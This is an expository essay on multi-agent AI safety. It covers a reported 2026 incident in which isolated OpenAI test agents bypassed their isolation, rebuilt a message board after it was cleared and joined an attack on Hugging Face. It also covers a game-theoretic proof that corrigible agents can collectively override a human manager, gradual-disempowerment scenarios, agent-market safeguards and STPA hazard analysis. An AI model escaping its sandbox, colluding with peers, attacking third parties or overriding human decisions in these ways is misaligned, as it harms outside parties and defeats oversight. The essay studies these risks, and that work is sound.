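In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it intended to work separately. The agents bypassed their isolation and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports these counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

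Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws on a talk by OpenAI researchers to explain how being in a group affected the agents' behavior. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they should continue because their peers were doing so. Agents also used methods that others had shared, so some may have succeeded where they would have failed alone. OpenAI once cleared the agents' message board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Testing whether a single agent will break a rule when it gets stuck on a task doesn't show what it will do when it learns that many others have already broken the rule and left instructions.

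It is unclear whether the group made its members behave worse or gathered agents that were already misbehaving. Anderson leans towards the first explanation, but concedes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the messages may mainly have given agents a justification for what they were doing anyway. Agents inclined to object may never have seen the board, which would also explain why there is no sign that any agent tried to report or stop the attack.

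A controlled experiment could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could restart copies of the same agents from a point just before they found the board, let half see its messages, and compare how many in each group broke the rules. If the rates were similar, better training of individual agents would be the main remedy. If the agents that saw the messages broke the rules much more often, developers would also have to limit what agents can learn from one another.

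OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weaker refusals of hacking-related requests, so the share that joined the attack is a poor predictor of how agents in ordinary products would behave. But the tendency to coordinate may not be specific to one company. Anderson reports that OpenAI partly blames training in which agents learn to take orders from an orchestrator. He also describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

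### Agents that accept correction, in a group that does not

Shen and colleagues showed by experiment that a group can lack a property its members have. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove a similar result for *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. They extend an earlier model of a single agent that is unsure whether a planned action would be good or bad. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The person knows the action's true value but sometimes chooses wrongly. An agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as both alternatives.

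Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\beta$ measure how error-prone the person is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent is corrigible exactly when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

An uncertain agent gains from asking someone who knows more, but an agent does better acting on its own when it is nearly sure of the answer or expects the person to make many mistakes.

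In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone and the other campaign to lose 0.48. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait for the manager if the other campaign were off. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%. The table gives the profit each agent expects, with the first agent's figure before the second's.

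| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, the first can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by overriding the manager instead. The second then does better by overriding the manager too, which raises its own expected profit from 0.03 to 0.10. The risk for each agent is that if it waits, the manager will run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Both agents therefore override the manager, and this is the only combination of choices in which neither can gain by changing only its own. Each would have had a higher expected profit if both had waited.

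The formula also explains why the first agent stops waiting. With the second campaign already running, what matters is how much the first campaign adds. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the two campaigns when each runs alone, that is

$$z = (0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2) - u_2 = 0.4u_1 - 0.4u_2.$$

The first agent expects $z$ to be $0.4 \times 0.48 + 0.4 \times 0.48$, or 0.384. The variance of $z$ is $0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32$, so the limit for waiting is now 0.16, and the agent has become too confident to ask. Its opinion of its own campaign has not changed, but it now compares it with one it dislikes.

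If the values of the two actions add up, $z$ equals $u_1$ whatever the other agent does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group of corrigible agents is then corrigible, whatever its size. They call this case "knife-edge" because a small departure from addition can break the guarantee. For example, an agent with $\mu = 0.4$ waits, but if running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, the relevant mean rises to 0.55 and the agent acts. With the same bonus, an agent with $\mu = 0.1$ would still wait, so a small departure matters only to agents already close to the limit.

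The model also assumes that agents decide at the same moment, cannot talk to each other and have fixed beliefs. Agents that could make binding promises might agree to wait, since both would gain. The problem also depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose the most profitable option, waiting could never lower an agent's expected profit. Nobody has shown that language-model agents weigh their options in this way. Like the proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, this proof gives no estimate of how often real groups would fail. It does suggest a repair that requires no change to the agents, which is to give each campaign its own budget. Running one campaign would then no longer take money from the other, and both agents would go back to asking the manager.

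## The scenario of an economy run by interacting AI systems

The manager in the advertising example could separate two agents by giving each its own budget. No one has that kind of control over a whole economy in which automated firms trade and compete. Several researchers argue that interaction between such firms, and between them and governments, could end in catastrophe even if no single system sought one. Nobody has observed anything like this, so the case for it depends on the premises of their arguments.

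### Decisive and accumulative risk

An *existential risk* is a possible outcome that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause one. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken markets, institutions and public trust until a shock they would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

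The amplification formula from the flash crash illustrates the accumulative route. If $g$ rose slowly from 0.5 to 0.95 over ten years, the total selling after a given shock would grow from two to twenty times the size of the shock. An investigator who looked only at the final crash would blame the shock, although it was no larger than earlier ones.

Researchers usually class manipulation, surveillance and job losses as social risks and treat existential risk as a separate subject. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, reducing social harms also reduces existential risk. But Kasirzadeh does not estimate how much damage would bring society to the point of collapse, so the hypothesis describes how collapse could happen but not how likely it is. The next three arguments also describe gradual processes, but none of them involves a final shock.

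### Systems that pursue what they can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts persuading someone to vote for a candidate with helping them decide whether they should. Software can learn to persuade by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. It cannot learn to help in the same way, because there is no quick way to measure whether the person decided well. Machine learning will therefore advance measurable goals faster than other goals.

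Institutions will try to steer these AI systems with proxies, such as profit as a measure of value to customers or reported crime as a measure of safety. The harder the systems optimise for a proxy, the less well it measures what it was meant to. On a smaller scale, Facebook rewarded posts that drew comments, and its own researchers linked this to angrier posts.

People can repair a proxy, at least at first. Suppose a city pays a security company to lower the number of reported burglaries, and the company's software finds that a longer report form discourages people from reporting. The city notices and pays according to a survey of residents instead. The software then learns which reassuring messages improve the survey results. Christiano expects such repairs to work until the whole system becomes too complex for people to find the next one. People then give that job to software too, and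 judge the software by another measurement.

The AI systems in this scenario are coupled through information, because people use one system's output to judge another. Selection favours whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone. People can intervene as long as they can still check a measurement against what it is supposed to measure, for instance by sending someone to ask residents about burglaries they never reported.

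The weakest premise is that people will lose this ability, since better software could also improve the checking. Christiano's argument assumes that developers fail at *intent alignment*, which means building systems that try to do what their users want. A system that tried to help the city would point out that the long form was discouraging victims. His post also describes a different scenario, in which training produces systems that seek influence for themselves, but that danger does not come from interaction alone.

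### Firms that trade mainly with one another

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which software for managers soon does most of their work, and firms that refuse it fall behind. The most automated firms make deals fastest, so they increasingly deal with one another. Those in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing come to form a *production web* that needs nothing from firms outside it.

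Each firm in the web roughly maximises production in its own industry, so goods become cheap and people are pleased. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content, and auditors cannot follow deals that the firms settle in their own digital currencies. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. Production gradually uses up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

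Trade is the coupling, and growth does the selecting. Let $s_t$ be the automated firms' share of the economy after $t$ years, $a$ their yearly growth rate and $h$ the growth rate of all other firms. Then

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{1+a}{1+h}\right)^t.$$

If automated firms start with 5% of the economy and grow by 10% a year while the rest grows by 2%, they make up half of the economy after about 39 years. If they grow by 30% a year, this takes about 12 years. The time left for a response therefore depends strongly on the difference in growth rates. These figures are not forecasts, because firms can switch from one group to the other and growth rates change.

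Critch retells the story with different actors carrying out the steps, and the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. He uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

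If competition works like this, shutting down or improving one company will not be enough. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as give AI systems better goals. In his story, by the time governments try to close the web, they would have to fight a civil war to do it. The time to act is earlier, while automated firms still need outside suppliers, banks and workers.

The story does not explain well why serving people should slow a firm down. A firm that served its shareholders could automate as fully and trade as quickly as any other, and the shareholders could still forbid it to use up their drinking water. It would fall behind its rivals only if such restraint slowed its growth. This would sometimes happen, for example if the firm paid out profits that a rival reinvested. The argument depends on how much growth the firm would lose, which nobody has estimated.

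### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do without Christiano's condition, because their argument applies even if every AI system does what its user asks. It makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work.
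3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards conduct that harms people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company turns wealth into political influence.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending about 70%, so most production is both by people and for people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. *Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same.

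Oil states offer some support for this, but the outcome is not inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway is only a partial counterexample, because the state still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

Companies adopt AI to lower costs, governments adopt it for fear of falling behind rival states, and individuals may find an AI companion more patient than a friend. Remedies are also harder because the economy, the state and culture affect one another. If a government replaces lost wages with payments, people keep their income but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another.

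*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same danger more narrowly, as a path from job losses to people being unable to afford basic necessities. It places much of the risk management downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Such measures would prevent poverty but would not restore the influence people had lost.

People have the most power to intervene while institutions still depend on their labor and taxes, because they can strike or refuse to pay. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since the more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. They concede that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

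### Would people not correct the course?

Owners can dismiss managers, voters can replace governments, and courts can punish firms. In the production web, courts don't restrain the firms because their goods are cheap and competition law deals mainly with harm to consumers. Critch's story overlooks the other laws a firm breaks when it poisons drinking water, however low its prices are. His stronger point is that enforcement has to keep pace with the firms. The European Commission's decision on Temu came about two years after the assessment it faulted, and a fast-growing group of firms could change a great deal in that time.

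Aligned AI assistants might also warn their users, but a warning helps only someone who can act on it. Suppose an assistant tells a shopkeeper that local suppliers will disappear if every shop automates its buying, and that her shop will close if she alone refuses. She may believe both and automate anyway. Assistants would help more if they also arranged an agreement among the shopkeepers, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on tools for this kind of bargaining.

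Critch's post reminded another writer to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), drafted a few months earlier. It describes a society that does badly even though it handles AI more competently than the writer expects. Alignment is also harder in the story than the writer expects, and the writer places the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The story is meant to illustrate what could happen, not to forecast it.

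The broadest objection is that these arguments assume coordination failures that markets and states often solve. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest, organised resistance and changes of opinion. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology creates possibilities but people decide whether to pursue them.

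The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They devote a section to checks and balances, and argue that the links that let one institution restrain another also let it corrupt that institution, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence politicians and public attitudes. But their examples show that checks can fail and don't establish that they usually do. Jedlička is right that any estimate of the risk has to include people's resistance. His own alternative is also worrying. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause sudden social upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before the technology arrives.

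### Observations that could test the arguments

Another objection is that the scenarios are hard to refute, because prosperity and rising wages are compatible with both safety and danger. Christiano writes that people really would be getting richer for a while, and that there may be no clear moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages first rise and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

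If warnings of a catastrophe lead voters to demand strict limits and no catastrophe follows, no one can be sure whether the warnings were wrong or helped prevent one.

The separate premises are easier to test than the final outcome. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of income that goes to AI systems, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, the amount that AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. These measurements could help establish some of the observations below.

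| Argument | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals | Each repaired measure fails sooner than the last, and only software can find the next repair | Independent checks keep finding bad measures, and real outcomes improve after repairs |
| Production web | Firms with the least human review outgrow their rivals and buy mostly from one another | Firms that keep human review hold their market share, and automated firms still need outside suppliers |
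| Gradual disempowerment | Where governments rely less on citizens' work and taxes, citizens lose influence over policy | Citizens keep their influence even as their share of work and taxes falls |

None of these observations would be conclusive alone. A fall in labour's share of income, for example, might come from weaker unions or higher rents. Comparing countries that adopt AI at different speeds would be more informative, much as the study of German petrol stations compared markets with different numbers of adopters.

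### Many bounded services instead of one agent

Much of the older literature on superintelligence imagined one general agent with its own goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead describes *comprehensive AI services*, in which AI systems are products of research and development that provide services by performing tasks. Together, these services could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), Drexler said that agents would be useful products within this technology but not central to it.

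The case for safety depends on each service having a limited task. A translation service, for example, finishes when it has delivered the text. Its users can test how well it translates, replace it, or have a competing service check its work. It has little use for extra money or for avoiding shutdown, whereas an agent pursuing an open-ended goal might benefit from both.

One weakness of this scenario is that an owner who simply wants to be richer might pay a great deal for an agent that looks for ways to make money without supervision. Separate services may also be less independent than they appear, because many of them can run on the same language model and share its errors.

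More importantly, bounded services protect against a single system taking over, while the three arguments above concern harm from many systems acting together. The production web could consist entirely of bounded services for management, design and bargaining. The invented retailer's forecaster also had a narrow task, and it helped fill a warehouse with kettles.

### Rules for a market of agents

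In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) share much of Drexler's picture but treat it as a source of danger. They define *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and suggest that it might first appear as a *patchwork* of agents, none of them general by itself. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might assign the work while others find company filings, extract the figures and run calculations. Testing each agent separately would not show that the group could produce the report.

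In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues expected a patchwork of AI systems partly because single models lacked too many skills. They noted that most models failed at software tasks that would take a person three hours. In May 2026, METR put one model's limit at 16 hours or more, which weakens this reason. Their economic reason still holds, because companies will often prefer a cheap specialist to an expensive general model.

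Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence, starting with the design of the market. Agents would trade inside a *sandbox*, a controlled environment where people can monitor and close connections to the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that a completely sealed sandbox would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, but that any opening could let a crisis spread to the real economy. Human approval of important transactions would help, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could produce more requests than people can review.

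Within the market, every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic pauses would interrupt cascades. Agents would also pay for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95% duplicate text would pay a high fee, because the duplicates make every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. Before taking on risky work, an agent would deposit a bond and lose it if it misbehaved. If the bond is €1,000 and cheating brings in €300, inspectors have to catch more than 30% of cheating to make it unprofitable.

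The other layers are safety requirements for each agent, monitoring of the whole market, and outside regulation through liability, insurance and limits on concentrated power. Monitors would look for groups of agents that work together closely and suddenly become more capable. The monitors would keep some warning thresholds secret, because agents might learn to stay just below a published threshold.

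Tomašev and colleagues rely on the layers failing independently. If each layer misses a tenth of dangerous events, four independent layers together miss only one in 10,000. But if the agents, the monitors and the AI judges that enforce contracts all run on the same model, they may all miss the same events. An assessor would need to test the layers together before relying on the one-in-10,000 figure.

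Safety checks also take time and money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for agents with safety certificates. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which addresses the same problem, lists a formal model of this competition among the things still missing from its framework for governing agents. Such a model matters because the same kind of competition drives the production web. If certified agents cost 10% more and customers cannot see any benefit, certification might drive the safer agents out of the market.

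*Institutional AI*, written in January 2026 as a response to the DeepMind proposals, focuses on enforcement. It proposes a *governance graph*, a formal map of who may act, what overseers can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how overseers record and review evidence. The graph is meant to make obeying the rules each agent's most profitable choice, whatever goals it learned in training. A companion paper applies the idea to pricing agents that might collude. However, penalties work only if overseers can recognise an offence, which is hard when agents collude tacitly through public prices, because there is no agreement to find.

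Both proposals also need someone to run the registry, hold the bonds and order the pauses. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful group of people, or the agents themselves, might take control of these functions. A company that controlled the registry could suspend its competitors' agents and claim that it did so for safety.

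## Hazard analysis of the whole system with STPA

The proposals for a market of agents all rely on someone being able to stop harmful behaviour in time. *System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, is a method for working out who in a system can do this and whether they would know when to. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed it for aircraft, spacecraft and other engineered systems.

STPA treats safety as a control problem. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process to keep it within limits and receives feedback about the result. An accident is a loss of this control, whether or not any part has broken.

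### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. To prevent pilots from braking in the air by mistake, its software checked for signs that the aircraft was on the ground, including a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear leg and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. But the crosswind made one side touch down first, and the wheels slid on the water instead of turning. According to slides by Thomas (2018), the wheel brakes did not work for four seconds and the reverse thrusters did not deploy for nine. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, killing two people and seriously injuring 51.

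The software worked as its designers intended. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons. In STPA terms, the software had a wrong *process model*, the information a controller uses about the state of what it controls.

Older methods explain accidents by the failure of parts. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the part-by-part method that Khlaaf objected to applying to AI, the analyst lists the possible failures of each component, with their causes and effects. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from the accident and works back to the failures that could produce it, joining them with "and" where several must happen together and with "or" where one is enough. An FMEA of the load sensors in Warsaw would have covered the effects of a false reading, but the readings were correct.

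*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) concludes that FMEA is poorly suited to finding failures that arise from unforeseen interactions. Fault trees can represent interactions, but an analyst has to notice them first. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose battery manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a smoke-removal system, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it.

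Suppose an analyst estimated that the smoke system would fail one time in a thousand when needed. Multiplying this by the battery malfunction rate of one in 10 million flight hours gives one uncontrolled release of smoke in 10 billion flight hours. However, if a battery malfunction always cuts power to the smoke system, the system fails every time, and the rate is one in 10 million. A good fault tree would include the shared power supply, but the calculation alone would not reveal it.

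Leveson and Thomas accept that part-by-part methods still work for many electromechanical systems. They also state that in every comparison, STPA has found everything the older methods found and more, at lower cost. However, they developed STPA, and they support this claim mainly by citing presentations at STPA workshops.

### The four steps at the retailer

**Losses and hazards.** An analyst begins by finding out what each person or group with a stake in the system cannot accept losing. For the retailer's pricing, forecasting and ordering, the list might be:

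- L1: The shop loses money on stock that it cannot sell.
- L2: Customers do not receive goods they have ordered.
- L3: Manufacturers lose money because they hire staff for orders that do not last.

The shop's own criterion for acceptable risk left out L3, but STPA allows any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable.

The analyst then describes the states of the whole system that could lead to these losses:

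- H1: Stock and open orders together exceed ten weeks' sales at the normal price (L1, L3).
- H2: Stock is too low to fill customers' orders (L2).

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping this list to about ten hazards at most and leaving out individual components. "The forecast is wrong" would be a poor entry because it names one possible cause and draws attention away from others. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, for example that stock and open orders must not exceed ten weeks' sales. A further constraint is that if they do, someone must find out and act before the loss grows.

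The next step is to draw a control diagram, which shows who controls what. Controllers with more authority go nearer the top. Down arrows show control actions and up arrows show feedback. Each row of the table describes one pair of arrows. The two managers are additions to the example.

| Controller | Controls | Control action | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Ordering component | Sets limits, pauses orders | Monthly stock report |
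| Sales manager | Pricing component | Sets goals and a price range | Weekly revenue |
| Forecaster | Ordering component | Sends a demand forecast | Weekly sales, without prices |
| Ordering component | Stock | Places and cancels orders with manufacturers | Stock on hand, open orders |
| Pricing component | Customers' demand | Raises or cuts the price | Revenue, stock on hand |

Although the forecaster only supplies numbers, the analyst treats it as a controller because the ordering component follows those numbers automatically. The diagram already shows that the forecaster does not receive planned prices and the pricing component does not receive open orders. The managers cannot supply this information, because one sees only stock and the other only revenue.

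**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst considers four ways each control action could lead to a hazard. The controller might not give it, might give it when it does harm, might give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or might stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table applies these to three of the retailer's control actions. Each cell describes the circumstances that would make the action, or its absence, unsafe.

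| Control action | Not given | Given when harmful | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or kept too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering component orders stock | Stock will not cover customers' orders (H2) | The order assumes that discounted sales will last (H1) | The order goes out before the coming weeks' prices are settled (H1) | Repeat orders continue after a discount ends (H1) |
| Pricing component cuts the price | A surplus will not sell at the normal price (H1) | Stock cannot cover the extra sales (H2) | The discount starts before the goods arrive (H2) | The discount ends before the stock bought for it has sold (H1) |
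| Purchasing manager pauses orders | Stock and open orders pass ten weeks' sales (H1) | Stock is already low (H2) | The pause comes after orders are binding (H1) | The pause continues after the surplus has sold (H2) |

At this stage the analyst does not ask how likely each case is, or whether some safeguard already prevents it.

**Loss scenarios.** The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. A controller may act on missing or wrong feedback, follow a badly designed rule or have a wrong model of the process it controls. The analyst also looks for ways a sound control action could have no effect, for instance if the purchasing manager pauses orders after the manufacturer has shipped the goods.

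The kettles illustrate the first kind of scenario. The forecaster lacked the price behind the extra sales. The pricing component received the stock on hand but not the 12,000 kettles on order, so it ended the discount as if they did not exist. The purchasing manager could have intervened, but the monthly report arrived after the order had become binding. Three requirements follow:

| Unsafe control action | Safety requirement |
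|---|---|
| The ordering component places an order that assumes discounted sales will last | The size of an order must reflect expected sales at the prices planned for the weeks it covers |
| The pricing component ends a discount before the stock bought for it has sold | A discount must not end until the ordering component has recalculated its open orders and cancelled any surplus it can |
| The purchasing manager does not pause orders when stock and open orders pass ten weeks' sales | The manager must receive a warning the same day, and the order must stay cancellable until the manager has answered it |

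The requirement on order size does not specify how to meet it. Giving the forecaster the planned price might not be enough, because its historical data hardly show how price affects sales. Leaving discounted weeks out of the data would be cruder but would work for the kettles. The forecast would return to 1,000 a week, and the shop would buy 8,000 kettles and sell them in eight weeks.

The warning to the manager is useful even when nobody has foreseen the cause of a surplus. An order for 12,000 kettles is twelve weeks' sales at the normal price, so it would trigger the warning at once. But if the warning system took its figure for normal sales from the forecaster, ten weeks' sales would be 15,000 kettles and the order would not trigger a warning. The warning system therefore needs its own record of sales in weeks without a discount.

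### Applications to AI

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who build machine-learning products and found them open to STPA and FMEA when the methods were first described to them. The paper concludes that both methods could give practitioners' work on social and ethical risks a suitable structure. These were first reactions, so they are weak evidence of how well either method works.

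Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, then carried out STPA on three real projects. One was a Dutch system that used linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Another was a Canadian project in which a program trained by reinforcement learning adjusts diabetic patients' insulin without a person approving each dose. In the third, artists used text-to-image models to make storyboards. The losses they listed included death and injury, but also patients' privacy, doctors' reputations and artists' creativity.

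The four kinds of unsafe control action needed little change, but the control diagrams needed more. It is usually clear which part of an aircraft controls which. In a hospital, this can depend on the rules for using a program. The sepsis program advises doctors, so it would naturally go below them in the diagram, but it in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on its alarms. Rismani and colleagues therefore recommend drawing control relationships for each context of use.

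They also found a type of loss scenario that they consider specific to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. In another common scenario, this one organisational, teams trained models on data that other people had collected earlier and had no channel for reporting problems back to them. The developers of the retailer's forecaster have the same difficulty, since they have no contact with the supplier of the pricing component.

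One researcher carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published work and with experts. No second team analysed the same systems with another method. The study therefore shows that STPA can be applied to quite different kinds of machine learning, but not that it finds more hazards than other methods.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) comes closer to a comparison. It applies STPA to the situation in a published sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In that situation, an AI company uses a language-model agent for internal research without knowing how far it can trust the agent. Mylius mapped the people, models and software that constrain the agent, then explored how four of the control actions identified this way could become unsafe.

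Mylius reports "a number of novel causal factors", some technical and others involving people, daily operations or the company's organisation. He gives no count of new hazards, and the study was not designed to produce one. Its 18 hazards came from a threat model that he assumed the company already had, and he followed only one of them through the analysis. STPA added further explanations of how that known hazard could arise.

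The comparison also favoured STPA because the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges this and says that other systematic methods might have found the same factors. His result supports using some structured method, but it does not show that the method has to be STPA. He also found that AI companies' published safety frameworks do not describe a structured method.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) use STPA to study how people might lose control of advanced AI. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA's steps to programs trained by reinforcement learning, whose behaviour does not divide neatly into engineered components.

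### Effort and the analyst's judgement

An STPA takes time, much of it spent learning how the system works. For the insulin project, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. For the image models, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The three projects together required nine control diagrams. Thomas (2024) says newcomers need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient.

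Mylius replies that a company can start with its most serious losses and reuse much of the work later. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but the judgement about the incidents was made in hindsight, and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, co-wrote the report on the pilot. Even so, five months of part-time work costs little compared with one serious failure at a company of that size. For a small shop that rents its software from four suppliers, the analysis may cost more than the losses it could expect from failures.

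Two analysts can also reach different results. At the retailer, one might leave the pricing component outside the system boundary because a supplier owns it. All four of its unsafe control actions would then be missing from the table, as would the requirement about ending discounts. The four standard questions help analysts notice how a known control action could go wrong, but they do not help them notice that a controller is missing from the diagram.

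STPA shares this weakness with FMEA, which Shefa and Topcu also describe as dependent on the analyst's judgement. An advantage of STPA is that its diagram records part of that judgement. Someone from the pricing supplier could look at the retailer's diagram and point out a missing arrow without knowing anything about hazard analysis.

### Diagrams that go out of date

According to the National Academies, safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system, but learned components in changing environments need continual retraining. If the retailer retrains its forecaster every night, the forecaster's response to a discount can change while the diagram stays the same. An analyst's judgment in March that a two-week discount barely affects the forecast could be wrong by June.

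Agents create a harder problem because they can add connections themselves. A diagram of OpenAI's test drawn before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have shown no arrows between the agents, but they later found a way to exchange messages. STPA could have helped beforehand if the analyst had asked how the agents' isolation might fail. But anyone who took the diagram as a description of the running system would have missed those messages.

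Defenders of STPA expect the diagram to need updating. Rismani and colleagues recommend repeating the steps throughout a system's life, and *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012), the book that introduced the method, has a section on controls that degrade over time. But it is hard to know when to repeat the analysis. The retailer could log which components send data to which others and compare the log with the diagram every week. This would reveal a new link between two programs, but not coupling through customers, such as the effect of a price on sales, because no message passes between the components.

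### Lessons from older disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent defence of this kind of analysis. It extends the case against relying on component tests to cover a model's scores for accuracy (commonly measured by AUC), fairness and robustness.

In several of their examples, evidence that was sound in one setting was misleading in another. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. The version in the airliner differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. In US healthcare, a model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

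Kroll and colleagues also object to calculating risk by multiplying the failure probabilities that manufacturers give for their components. Those figures often assume proper maintenance, and the calculation can hide how components affect one another, as in the battery example.

Kroll and colleagues' cases strongly support looking beyond components, but they do not test STPA. All the cases are disasters, so we cannot learn from them how often component tests are enough. Some also point to a problem that no method of analysis can solve. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some of the people working on it knew that its seals were dangerous, but the organisation failed to bring that knowledge together and act on it. Analysts using STPA can include managers as controllers and examine which warnings reach them, but the managers still decide whether to commission the analysis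 and what to do with it. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend senior safety posts and rewards for people who raise awkward objections.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes similar recommendations. It says a system safety assessment should check whether a critical system keeps working despite human error, a hostile insider or the failure of a single component. The assessment should also examine a company's procedures and incentives, the effects of its AI on society, and the risks that arise when several AI systems and people interact.

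The section on system safety does not prescribe a method and notes that such audits are still uncommon in AI. STPA suits the parts of this task within one organisation. Effects beyond it are harder to analyse because the retailer cannot draw the control diagrams of other shops that order from the same manufacturer.

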